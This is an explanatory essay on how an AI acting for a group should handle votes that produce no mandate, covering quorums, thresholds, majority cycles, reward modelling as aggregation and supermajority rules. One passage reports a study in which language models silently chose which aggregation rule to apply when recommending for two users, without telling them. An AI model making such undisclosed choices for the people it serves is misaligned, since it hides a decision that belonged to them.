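# What an AI acting for a group should do when the group reaches no decision

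## How groups decide, and how an AI comes to act for them

A group makes a decision when its members, who may want different things, settle on one outcome for all of them. They may vote, bargain, or let someone choose on their behalf. Social choice theory, which draws on economics, political science and mathematics, is the study of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one collective result. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) now need it too, because AI systems recommend, moderate and act for groups whose members disagree. Sometimes such a group votes or answers a survey, and no option gets enough support to count as a decision. The system must then either act without a decision or do nothing, and both choices affect the members.

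### The terms of a group decision

Suppose a housing cooperative has 100 members, who own their building together, and an AI steward that orders repairs and pays the bills for them. Every year the members have to agree on a maintenance budget. Twenty want to spend 20 thousand, another twenty want 30 thousand, and the other three groups of twenty want 40, 50 and 60 thousand. Each member prefers budgets closer to their own figure. A member who wants 30 thousand would therefore prefer 40 to 50, and would like 20 and 40 equally.

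Social choice theorists call a person's ordering of outcomes from better to worse that person's preferences. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns all the members' preferences into one group result. Examples include taking a majority vote between two budgets and averaging everyone's figure.

Most groups set a threshold, the share of support a proposal needs to pass. If all 100 members of a group vote, a proposal needs 51 yes votes under simple majority rule. A threshold above one half is called a supermajority; a two-thirds supermajority would require 67 of those 100 votes. Groups may also set a quorum. A participation quorum is a minimum turnout, such as 50 members voting. An approval quorum is a minimum number of yes votes, such as 40, regardless of turnout.

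A mandate is a group result that meets the quorum and threshold fixed in advance and so authorises the AI to act. Suppose the cooperative votes on a new roof, and its rules require at least 50 voters and a two-thirds majority. If 60 members vote and 45 of them say yes, the steward has a mandate to order the roof. If only 35 say yes, the steward has no mandate, even though most voters wanted the roof. The remedy for a vote that falls short depends on the cause, such as low turnout or evenly split opinion.

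### The status quo and the reversion point

The status quo is the state of affairs that holds now. The reversion point is the outcome that takes effect if a proposal fails. People often treat the two as synonyms because they often coincide. If the members reject a proposal to repaint the stairwell, for example, it keeps its present colour. The two differ when something expires. Suppose the contract for servicing the lift ends on 31 December and the members vote on renewing it. In December, the status quo is that a mechanic services the lift. The reversion point is that nobody services it from 1 January, so if the proposal fails, the members' situation changes even though the steward has done nothing.

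Governments face the same difference. Louk and Gamage (2015), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, compared ordinary legislation in the United States with budgets. When a bill to amend an ordinary law fails, the old law usually stays in force. When a budget expires and legislators haven't passed a new one, the government shuts down, as the federal government did in October 2013. Louk and Gamage prefer to say that budgets have no meaningful default, though they concede in a note that one could call the shutdown the default. Calling it the default is more useful for anyone designing a system, because something always happens after a failed vote. There is therefore always a reversion point, even if hardly anyone wanted that outcome.

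In the older literature, "status quo" can mean the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, used it for whatever prevails if voters reject a proposal, such as zero spending or the previous year's spending. They reported that an Oregon school district could levy a certain sum without asking the voters. The formula for that sum started from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916 and added 6 percent a year, regardless of what the schools currently spent. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, report that the spending level after a failed vote in Oregon was often zero or very low until 1987. From then until 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's nominal budget, which raised the reversion point to current spending, or near it after allowing for inflation.

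For an AI acting for a group, the reversion point comes from a default rule, which fixes what the system does when it has no mandate. One such rule is "Without a new budget, pay for urgent repairs only." Another is "Without a new budget, spend what we spent last year." The two would leave the cooperative's members in quite different positions, partly because whoever decides which proposal goes to the vote can exploit a bad reversion point.

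### Arrow's theorem

A group that decides by majority vote may still need a default rule, because majority voting can fail to produce a winner even with only three voters. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

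The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no procedure based on people's rankings can always produce a collective ranking, whatever those people prefer, and also meet three conditions. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the procedure must follow a unanimous preference, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person's preferences always prevail.

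A steward cannot use Arrow's theorem to decide what to do after a failed vote. The theorem concerns rankings of three or more options, and a vote can fail with only two, yes and no. It also assumes that people might hold any preferences at all, whereas each of the cooperative's members has one favourite figure and likes others less the further they are from it. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority comparisons never form a cycle. An even number of voters can produce awkward ties, but the cooperative's members happen to avoid that problem, so majority comparisons rank their possible budgets consistently. The members can still miss a two-thirds threshold, in which case the default rule determines what happens.

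One practical lesson from Arrow's theorem is that every aggregation rule lacks some desirable property. Designers must choose among rules whose results can differ starkly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
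|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and passes those six ballots to their next choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from head-to-head majorities, drops the narrowest where they run in a circle, and puts B first. The three rules pick three different winners from the same ballots.

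### Three ways in which an AI acts for a group

The simplest case is recommending a single option to several users, as when two friends ask a chatbot to pick a restaurant. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how three language models handle such requests when reasonable aggregation rules point to different options. In one test case, the first user rated five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Adding up the ratings favours the third option, which has the highest total, 10, but leaves the first user with a 1. Protecting the less satisfied user favours the fourth option, which totals only 8 but gives both users a 4.

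Du gave each model 1,200 conflicts of this kind, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When the request did not mention who should choose the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol committed to one option in 93.3 percent of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9 percent. On the invented ratings, however, GPT's recommendations matched the option with the highest total 95.5 percent of the time, and Claude's 43.9 percent. All three models applied either rule without error when Du told them which to use, so inability does not explain the difference. The study covered only two users, numerical ratings and a single exchange. Even so, a pair of users who received one of these recommendations would have had little sign that it depended on a choice between rules.

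An AI may also run a shared process for the group, such as moderating discussions, managing the budget or counting votes. In October 2025, Microsoft added Groups to its assistant Copilot, for sessions of up to 32 people in which Copilot summarises the discussion, proposes options, tallies votes and splits up tasks (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI also offered group chats for planning and making decisions together (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025), but began to wind them down on 9 July 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*).

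The cooperative's steward belongs with these shared processes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally models a single agent that serves many people at once. Each user has a level of authority, and someone outside the system assigns each user a priority weight. The agent may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, and it may reveal information only to people the policy authorises to see it. A hierarchy like this settles a conflict between a manager and an employee, but not one among 100 cooperative members of equal standing. Giving the members equal weights does not solve the problem, because an agent that looks for the action with the best weighted score will normally find one, whether or not the members have authorised anything.

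The largest groups are the users of general-purpose models, whose developers set rules of behaviour for millions of people who will never meet or vote. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral theory. Conitzer and colleagues observe that someone must still decide who has a say in those principles. Bai and colleagues, who trained a model on a written "constitution" in 2022, described their way of choosing its principles as fairly ad hoc. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating a deployed AI system as a kind of aggregation rule and judging it by how it responds to the preferences of the people it affects. They note that, at present, a small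 number of decision-makers typically make the important design choices.

### Training on human feedback as aggregation

Developers also combine the judgements of many people when they train a model, usually without thinking of it as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts how the raters will divide:

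share of raters preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided one. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

If raters differ because they value different things, and not only through slips of attention, the score is a group result rather than a measurement, and the fitting procedure is an aggregation rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the best-fitting scores rank responses as the Borda count would, provided the developers know exactly how raters divide over every pair of responses and each response can take any score. The Borda count ranks each response by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly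 drawn alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others detest.

Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, discarding the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this switches the procedure to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. If the 23 voters in the table are raters, and A, B and C are three responses to a prompt, C receives the highest score when the full shares are used. With majority verdicts alone, every response wins one contest and loses one, so the three scores are equal and the raters have reached no decision. In the ideal case, training then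 leaves the three responses in the same proportions as before, which makes the starting model the reversion point.

Practical reward models depart from the ideal case because one set of parameters has to score all responses. Ge and colleagues proved that a fitted linear reward model can even score one response above another that every rater prefers. The standard procedure also has no threshold or quorum. A reward model produces scores whether the raters were nearly unanimous or evenly split, and the language model answers its users in either case.

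The cooperative's members can at least notice that they have not decided. Suppose they vote on the maintenance budget and no proposal reaches the threshold. The boiler still needs its inspection in January, and the invoices still arrive. What rule should the steward follow when no result authorises action, and who gains from it?

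## Finding out why there is no decision

Before the steward falls back on a default rule, it should find out why the vote produced no mandate. A reminder may fix low turnout, but it won't break a tie when every member has voted. Six kinds of failure call for different responses, and a single vote can fail in more than one of these ways.

### Too few answers

Suppose only 35 of the cooperative's 100 members vote on the new roof, and 30 of them say yes. Support is 86 percent, above the two-thirds threshold, but the rules require 50 voters. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) calls this a null result, because there is too little evidence to say whether the members agree. It uses "negative result" only for a vote that meets its quorum and still shows no agreement, such as 35 yes votes out of 60.

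The steward should collect more answers after a null result. After a negative result, it already has the answers, and asking the same 60 people the same question next week will probably not change much. Systems can easily fail to distinguish the two results. For example, the social network X labels a fact-checking note "Needs More Ratings" both when hardly anyone has rated it and when raters are deadlocked.

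Low turnout can also be deliberate. Members who expect to lose may stay away so that the vote misses its quorum, a tactic known as quorum-busting. Reminders won't bring them in, so the steward should check whether the missing members come mostly from one side.

### A lead smaller than the sampling error

An AI system with thousands of users may poll only a sample of them. The margin of error indicates how far the sample's answer is likely to be from the whole group's. For a share p of n randomly chosen people, the usual formula is:

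margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If someone ran the same poll 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. When 52 percent of 400 people support a proposal, the margin is about 4.9 points, so true support could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 57 percent, and the poll doesn't show that a majority is in favour. Telling 52 percent from an even split would take a poll of roughly 2,400 people. The margin doesn't apply when everyone votes, so if 52 of the cooperative's 100 members say yes, a majority is in favour.

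Pew Research Center explains in *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* that the margin of error for the gap between two candidates is about twice the margin for either candidate's share, because a sample with too many supporters of one will usually have too few of the other. The same applies to the gap between two options in a group, so the 4-point lead of 52 over 48 has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

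Even these margins are too narrow in practice. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23 percent missed by more than their theoretical margin, when only 5 percent should have. Some of the extra error comes from voters who decide late, which matters less for a housing cooperative. Some comes from differences between people who answer polls and people who don't, and a bigger sample does not remove those.

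The result of a full count can also depend on very few votes. Several websites rank chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003 percent of the data, or three votes in 100,000, can change which model comes first. This is a worst case, because it depends on which votes are removed. But a steward can check any ballot the same way by finding how few votes would have to change to alter the result.

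### Support below the threshold

The vote with 35 yes and 25 no met its quorum and has no sampling error, but it fell short of the 40 yes votes that a two-thirds threshold requires. Whether this means the members have rejected the roof depends on how the cooperative wrote its rule.

Many rules have one quota, and count everything short of it as a rejection. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, define a rule with two. The group accepts a proposal if the share of yes votes, among those who vote, reaches an acceptance quota. It rejects the proposal if the share of no votes reaches a rejection quota. Otherwise the group as a whole abstains. The two quotas must add up to more than one, or the same vote could both accept and reject. With 60 people voting, the choice of quotas has these effects:

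| Rule | Yes votes to accept | Undecided | Yes votes that mean rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quota of two thirds | 40 or more | never | 39 or fewer |
| Two thirds to accept, two thirds to reject | 40 or more | 21 to 39 | 20 or fewer |
| Two thirds to accept, one half to reject | 40 or more | 31 to 39 | 30 or fewer |
| More than half to accept, more than half to reject | 31 or more | 30 | 29 or fewer |

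Under the single quota, 35 yes votes and 5 yes votes lead to the same recorded outcome, even though they reflect very different levels of support for the roof proposal. Flater argues that weak support for a change does not amount to agreement on the status quo, and that treating it as a no favours whoever benefits from things as they are. A single quota does always settle the matter, which some groups will want. An undecided zone is worth having only if the rules treat undecided proposals differently from rejected ones. For instance, the cooperative might let the steward bring back a new version of an undecided proposal but bar a rejected one for a year. Without such a rule, the extra category makes no difference, because the roof stays as it is in both cases.

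A rejection quota also needs ballots that record opposition. Flater points out that when each member picks one of several options, a vote for one option is not a vote against the others.

### Majority cycles

The 23 voters from the earlier example prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Suppose a steward puts two options to the vote and then sets the winner against the third. If it starts with A and B, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. A steward that reported only the last vote would be reporting a result determined by the order it chose. The proper test is to compare every pair of options. An option that beats each of the others is a Condorcet winner. If there is none, the group has either a cycle or a tie.

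Cycles are rare in public elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian ones. But about 26 percent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had no Condorcet winner. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Some of the polls without one were probably ties rather than cycles, since ties are more likely with few voters. Groups that use an AI to choose between several options probably resemble the voters in these polls more than a city's electorate, so the AI's designers should plan for cycles.

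Different methods for resolving a cycle can produce different winners. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes in the head-to-head count, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Worlobah wins under three established methods, and she also won the official instant-runoff count. Todd and Volić's method gives more weight to the size of each candidate's wins and losses, and under it Arab wins. Their method agreed with the established ones in only six of the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner.

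AI training can hide a cycle in majority preferences. In a cycle, every response loses to another, but a reward model's highest-scoring response cannot lose to one with a lower score, so no reward model can reproduce the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that only cycles prevent a reward model from reproducing majority preferences. The fitting procedure produces scores whether or not there is a cycle, so developers have to look for cycles in the raters' original comparisons.

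### Reasonable rules that pick different options

Voting rules can pick different winners even when there is no cycle. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices, Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, and Andy Montroll would have beaten every other candidate head to head. The city had adopted instant-runoff voting beforehand, so it still had a decision, and Kiss became mayor. The other two results are grounds for changing the rule before the next election.

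A group can lack a decision because nobody has chosen a rule for reaching one. This was true of the pairs of users in Du's study, and the language models picked a rule without telling them. A steward can detect the problem by applying every rule the members would consider acceptable to the same ballots. If every rule gives the same winner, the missing rule does no harm. If the winners differ, the steward has no mandate to act on any of them.

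*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a voting rule. The procedure splits the voters into two random halves, applies each candidate rule to both halves, and counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order, with ties counting half. It repeats this over many random splits and selects the rule whose rankings differ least on average. The aim is a result that does not depend much on who happened to take part. The machine learning conference NeurIPS ran a similar check on its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by giving some papers to two panels. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers.

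A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable but unfair, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. Someone must also draw up the list of candidate rules. The procedure is most useful when the group adopts both it and the list before anyone has seen the ballots, because a steward that introduced it afterwards would in effect be choosing the winner.

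### A winner that most people like less than the status quo

A vote can produce a clear winner that most of the group thinks leaves them worse off. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) gives an example from the political scientist Jeffrey Richelson with nine voters, three proposals (a, b and c) and the status quo, s.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
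| 3 | a | s | b | c |
| 4 | c | s | a | b |
| 2 | b | s | c | a |

Under plurality rule, c wins with four first places, the most of any option. But five of the nine voters, the three in the first row and the two in the last, prefer the status quo, s, to c. The status quo also beats a by 6 to 3 and b by 7 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, although nobody ranks it first. Instant-runoff voting also chooses c, after eliminating s for having no first places and then b.

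If the organisers leave s off the ballot, the same nine voters prefer a to b by 7 to 2, b to c by 5 to 4, and c to a by 6 to 3. A steward would diagnose a majority cycle and look for a way to break it, even though most members want none of the three proposals. Shapiro and Talmon argue that anyone who omits the status quo has in effect vetoed it, and that even a group choosing a restaurant should have the option of staying at home.

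Their test discards every option that does not beat the status quo in a head-to-head majority vote. If nothing survives, the status quo remains. Richelson (1984) had pursued the same aim in *Social choice and the status quo*, looking for procedures that never select an option that would lose to the status quo. Keeping the status quo on this basis is compatible with Flater's warning about reading a failed vote as support for it, because here the voters have compared it with each option.

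When the status quo is about to expire, as with the lift contract, the steward should compare the bids with the reversion point instead. "Keep the present contract" is no longer an option, and including it in the test could make every realistic bid fail.

If several options survive the test and form a cycle, Shapiro and Talmon list five ways to use the status quo:

- keep it
- take any surviving option
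- take the one with the largest majority over the status quo
- take the one that would change least
- apply one of the standard methods for cycles to the survivors

The cautious rule of keeping the status quo can go against every member's wishes. Suppose every member prefers any of three new roofs to the leaking one, but a majority prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the third, and another prefers the third to the first. The rule then keeps the leaking roof. Choosing the new roof with the largest majority over the leaking one avoids this, but those majorities are equal here because every member prefers all three, so the steward needs a further tie-break.

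### Asking why people disagree

Counting votes shows how far a group is from agreement but not why its members disagree. Some who vote against the roof may believe it doesn't leak. Others may accept that it leaks but think the money should go elsewhere. An inspection could change the votes of those who doubt the leak but is unlikely to change the others.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes sorting disagreements along these lines, for panels of AI agents that moderate online content. Five agents run on the same language model but have instructions to take different perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each decides whether to keep or remove a comment and writes down its reasons. The system measures how similar the reasons are in meaning, checks whether the conclusions agree, and chooses one of four actions. Cases that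 involve high risk or a legal requirement go to a person regardless of the result.

Wawer and Chudziak's *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a later, larger test on 1,000 comments from a collection that preserves each human rater's judgement. The five agents' conclusions counted as the same if at least four of them agreed.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' conclusions | Proposed action | Comments | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
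|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Act automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | Act, and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | Pass to a person | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the comments on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. Wawer and Chudziak then used the sorting to predict which comments were in the most disputed quarter. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses disputed comments or wrongly flags others. The sorting scored 0.59, against 0.51 for a method based only on how far the reasons differed and 0.50 for one based only on how the agents' votes split. The gains were similar with two other language models. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had identical instructions,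 so it came from the different perspectives rather than from asking five times.

This is decent evidence that the sorting helps find contested cases, but much weaker evidence for the four actions. Nobody checked whether more context settled the cases in the third row, or whether human reviewers did better with those in the fourth. Those two rows differ only modestly in human disagreement, 0.73 against 0.81. The first row is more awkward for the proposal, because the system would act automatically on comments that divided people more than those in the second row. However, 41 comments are too few to settle the point. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that an agent's written reasons may be rationalisations, and that human raters may disagree because a comment lacks context rather than because their values differ.

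Unclear rules can also keep a group from reaching a decision. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of AI agents sorting educational data into categories, and found that some disagreements revealed categories with fuzzy or overlapping boundaries. The remedy in such cases is to rewrite the categories.

All three studies examined AI agents, so applying their approach to the members of a group is an extrapolation. Trying it takes little effort, since a steward can ask members to explain each vote in a sentence.

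### From diagnosis to next step

The steward should check turnout and sampling error first, because the other tests are unreliable without enough answers. It should compare each option with the status quo before looking for a cycle, since Richelson's voters appear to have a cycle only when the status quo is left off the ballot.

| Kind of failure | Test | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few answers | Turnout is below the quorum | Extend the vote and contact people who have not answered, unless one side is staying away on purpose |
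| Lead within the sampling error | The margin of error is larger than the lead | Poll more people, or ask everyone |
| Winner worse than the status quo | A majority prefers the status quo to the winner | Keep the status quo if it is still available, and invite new proposals |
| Support below the threshold | The quorum is met, but yes votes fall short | Close the matter if no votes reach the rejection quota; otherwise ask for reasons, then gather facts or redraft |
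| Majority cycle | Every option loses to some other option | Use a tie-break that the group fixed in advance, and do not let the order of votes decide |
| Rules pick different options | Acceptable rules give different winners on the same ballots | Follow the rule fixed in advance; if there is none, ask the group to choose one before showing it the results |

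## Setting the threshold for action

The cooperative's vote of 35 to 25 for a new roof gives the steward a mandate under simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Since the threshold decides the matter, the cooperative should choose it for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the roof.

### The case for simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that meets four conditions:

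- It gives a result, which may be a tie, whatever the voters prefer.
- It treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots (anonymity).
- It treats both options alike, so the result reverses if every voter changes sides (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality because, with 60 people voting, the new roof needs 40 votes and the old roof needs only 21. Requiring two-thirds to reject the new roof as well would restore neutrality but break positive responsiveness, because a vote of 35 to 25 would stay undecided even if one opponent changed sides.

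May's theorem shows what a group gives up by raising the threshold, but not whether it is worth giving up. Neutrality between the options is attractive when the group is choosing between two colours of paint, but less so when one option is to sell the garden.

The political scientist Douglas Rae considered a member who doesn't yet know which proposals will come up. This member loses when the group adopts a proposal they oppose or rejects one they support. Rae argued in 1969 that simple majority rule minimises the combined chance of these losses, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year. For example, if 60 members say yes and 40 say no, passing the proposal disappoints 40 people and blocking it disappoints 60. Simple majority always disappoints the smaller side, so a member who is as likely as anyone else to be on either side loses least often under this rule.

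The advantage can be small. If all 100 members voted by tossing a coin, each would lose about 46 percent of the time under simple majority and about 50 percent under a two-thirds rule, which would block almost everything.

Rae and Taylor assumed that every member has the same chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, and that members are equally harmed when a proposal they oppose passes and when one they support fails. These assumptions may not hold in a housing cooperative. Ground-floor residents may lose every vote about the lift, and a mistaken sale of the garden is much harder to correct than a mistaken decision to keep it.

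### The case for a higher threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the harm to a member from decisions that others impose, such as a bill for a roof the member didn't want, against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as the threshold rises, and reaches zero under unanimity because everyone then has a veto. The time and effort increase with the threshold, and steeply near unanimity, where any single member can hold out for a favour. The best threshold is the one that minimises the total of the two. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about one half, and expected the best threshold to differ between kinds of decision.

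An AI steward can consult 100 members and redraft a proposal several times in a day, which makes agreement easier to reach and so favours a somewhat higher threshold. It can do little about members who hold out for favours. The first cost also leaves out the harm a group can do to a member by failing to act. Someone who lives under the leak is harmed every time a minority blocks the new roof, which is more likely under a unanimity rule. Rae's calculation includes this kind of harm.

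Higher thresholds can also prevent majority cycles. In a cycle of three options, each voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities. The smallest majority therefore contains at most two thirds of the voters, so a threshold above two thirds always breaks the cycle. The 23 voters in the earlier example formed majorities of 12, 13 and 15. A two-thirds threshold requires 16, so none would meet it.

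The same reasoning gives a threshold of three quarters for four options and nine tenths for ten. A budget can take any value, so the number of options cannot be used to set its threshold. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that the number of separate dimensions, d, can be used instead. A single maintenance figure has one dimension, and a budget with separate sums for the roof, lift and garden has three. A threshold above d/(d+1) guarantees at least one option that no other can defeat. Greenberg's proof requires a continuous range of options with fixed limits, and members who like a mixture of two options at least as much as the worse of the two.

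Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found a much lower bound in 1988, 1 − (d/(d+1))^d, by assuming more about the members.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's bound | Caplin and Nalebuff's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| As d grows without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% |

Caplin and Nalebuff's bound never exceeds about 63.2 percent, so a threshold of 64 percent is enough for any number of dimensions. The result holds if members prefer options closer to their own favourite and their favourites form one broad cluster instead of separate camps. Formally, the density of favourites must be concave, meaning that the density halfway between any two positions is at least the average of the densities at those positions. In 1991 Caplin and Nalebuff showed that, under somewhat weaker conditions, no alternative can win 64 percent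 of the vote against the average of everyone's favourites, which a steward can easily calculate.

The condition fails in divided groups, which are the most likely to reach no decision. Suppose three equal camps want very different combinations of roof and garden spending. Whatever the current budget is, two of the camps can find a change they both prefer. Together they have two thirds of the votes, so a 64 percent threshold would not stop the group from changing the budget again and again.

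In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) gives supermajority rules two purposes. They should protect the status quo from accidental majorities, such as one that exists only because several opponents are on holiday. They should also prevent the status quo from cycling, so that if a group applies its rule repeatedly to the same ballots, each time with the previous winner as the status quo, the result eventually settles.

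Schulze's own procedure shows that the second task doesn't need a high threshold. It first ranks all the options by a method that resolves cycles. An option can then replace the status quo only if it has the required majority over it and ranks higher. For the 23 voters, Schulze's method ranks B first, C second and A third. If A is the status quo and the threshold is a simple majority, C replaces A by 15 to 8. When the group applies the procedure again, B replaces C by 13 to 10. A majority of 12 to 11 prefers A to B, but A ranks below B, so B stays. The group can't return to an earlier option because each change moves up the ranking.

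A steward that ranks options this way needs a supermajority only to protect against accidental majorities. The cooperative could get some of that protection by requiring a second vote a month later.

### Whom a supermajority protects

The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2002) that supermajority rules, which people often defend as a protection for minorities, protect only a minority that likes the status quo. A minority that wants change has to find more allies than it would under simple majority. McGann's main example was the United States Senate, where opponents of civil rights bills used the supermajority needed to end debate to block them.

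He also thought that the instability of majority rule can help minorities. When a different majority can overturn any decision, the losers have a reason to stay in the group and look for new partners, and the winners have a reason to treat them well. This argument is weaker for irreversible actions such as selling the garden, because the losers can't buy it back by forming a new coalition.

Melissa Schwartzberg reached a similar conclusion about supermajorities in *Counting the Many* (2014). She argued that groups historically adopted them in place of unanimity, so that one stubborn or mistaken person couldn't block everyone else. When they replace simple majority, they make blocking easier, because they give more weight to the votes of people who want no change. Those people may be a vulnerable minority or the most comfortable members of the group.

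If everybody in the cooperative votes, ten members who need a wheelchair ramp must persuade 57 others under a two-thirds rule, compared with 41 under a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, any 34 members who don't want to pay can block the ramp.

### Thresholds and the cooperative's budget

The maintenance budget, where 20 members favour each of the five figures from 20 to 60 thousand, shows how much change a supermajority rule can prevent. Suppose all 100 members vote and a proposal needs 67 votes. If the budget is now 30 thousand, the 60 members who favour 40, 50 or 60 want to raise it, but they are seven votes short. If it is 50 thousand, the 60 who favour 20, 30 or 40 want to lower it and are also seven short. The group therefore can't change any budget from 30 to 50 thousand.

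Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. Its ends are the budgets favoured by two pivotal voters: the 67th member counting down from those who want to spend most, who favours 30 thousand, and the 67th counting up from those who want to spend least, who favours 50 thousand. The group can change a budget that lies outside the interval. For example, if the budget were 25 thousand, a proposal for 30 thousand would win 80 votes.

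Under simple majority, each count stops at its 51st member, who favours a budget of 40 thousand in both cases. That is the only stable budget, because at least 60 members would vote to move any other budget to 40 thousand.

| Yes votes required | Budgets that no proposal can change |
|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | 40 thousand only |
| 61 to 80 | 30 to 50 thousand |
| 81 to 100 | 20 to 60 thousand |

The interval grows in jumps. Raising the threshold from 51 votes to 60 doesn't reduce this cooperative's flexibility, but raising it to 61 freezes a range of 20 thousand. A steward can make the same kind of table by surveying members' favourite figures, so that the group can avoid setting a threshold just above a jump.

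A frozen budget can also drift away from what most people want. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the purchasing power of a 40 thousand budget falls to 30 thousand in nearly ten years. Throughout that time, 60 members want to restore it but can't, while the 40 members who wanted to spend less all along benefit without having to win a vote.

### Evidence from school bonds

US school districts provide evidence from real votes. In most states, a district needs voter approval to borrow money for buildings through bonds, which it repays from property taxes. The required majority is 55 percent in California, 60 percent in Washington and 67 percent in Idaho, according to *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025).

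California used to require a two-thirds vote to pass local school bonds. In March 2000 its voters rejected a proposal to lower the threshold to a simple majority, and in November they approved Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55 percent. Supporters pointed to overcrowded classrooms and unsafe buildings. Opponents replied that good bonds were already passing, as 62 percent of bonds had reached two thirds since 1996. In June 2022, a $275 million bond for the Fremont Union High School District passed with 55.7 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough under the old threshold.

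Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, collected 7,511 bond referenda held by 2,684 districts in eight states between 1995 and 2017. They recorded from the ballot texts how much each district wanted to borrow and what for. They then fitted a model in which a district decides whether to propose a bond, chooses its size and purpose, and puts it to voters, each of whom has a limit on the size of bond they would accept. The threshold determines which voter the district must win over.

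Under the model's average estimates, a bond of average size, about $8,600 per pupil, would pass roughly 80 percent of the time with a simple majority rule, 68 percent with a 55 percent threshold and 31 percent with a two-thirds threshold. In practice the drop is smaller, because districts ask for less when the threshold is high.

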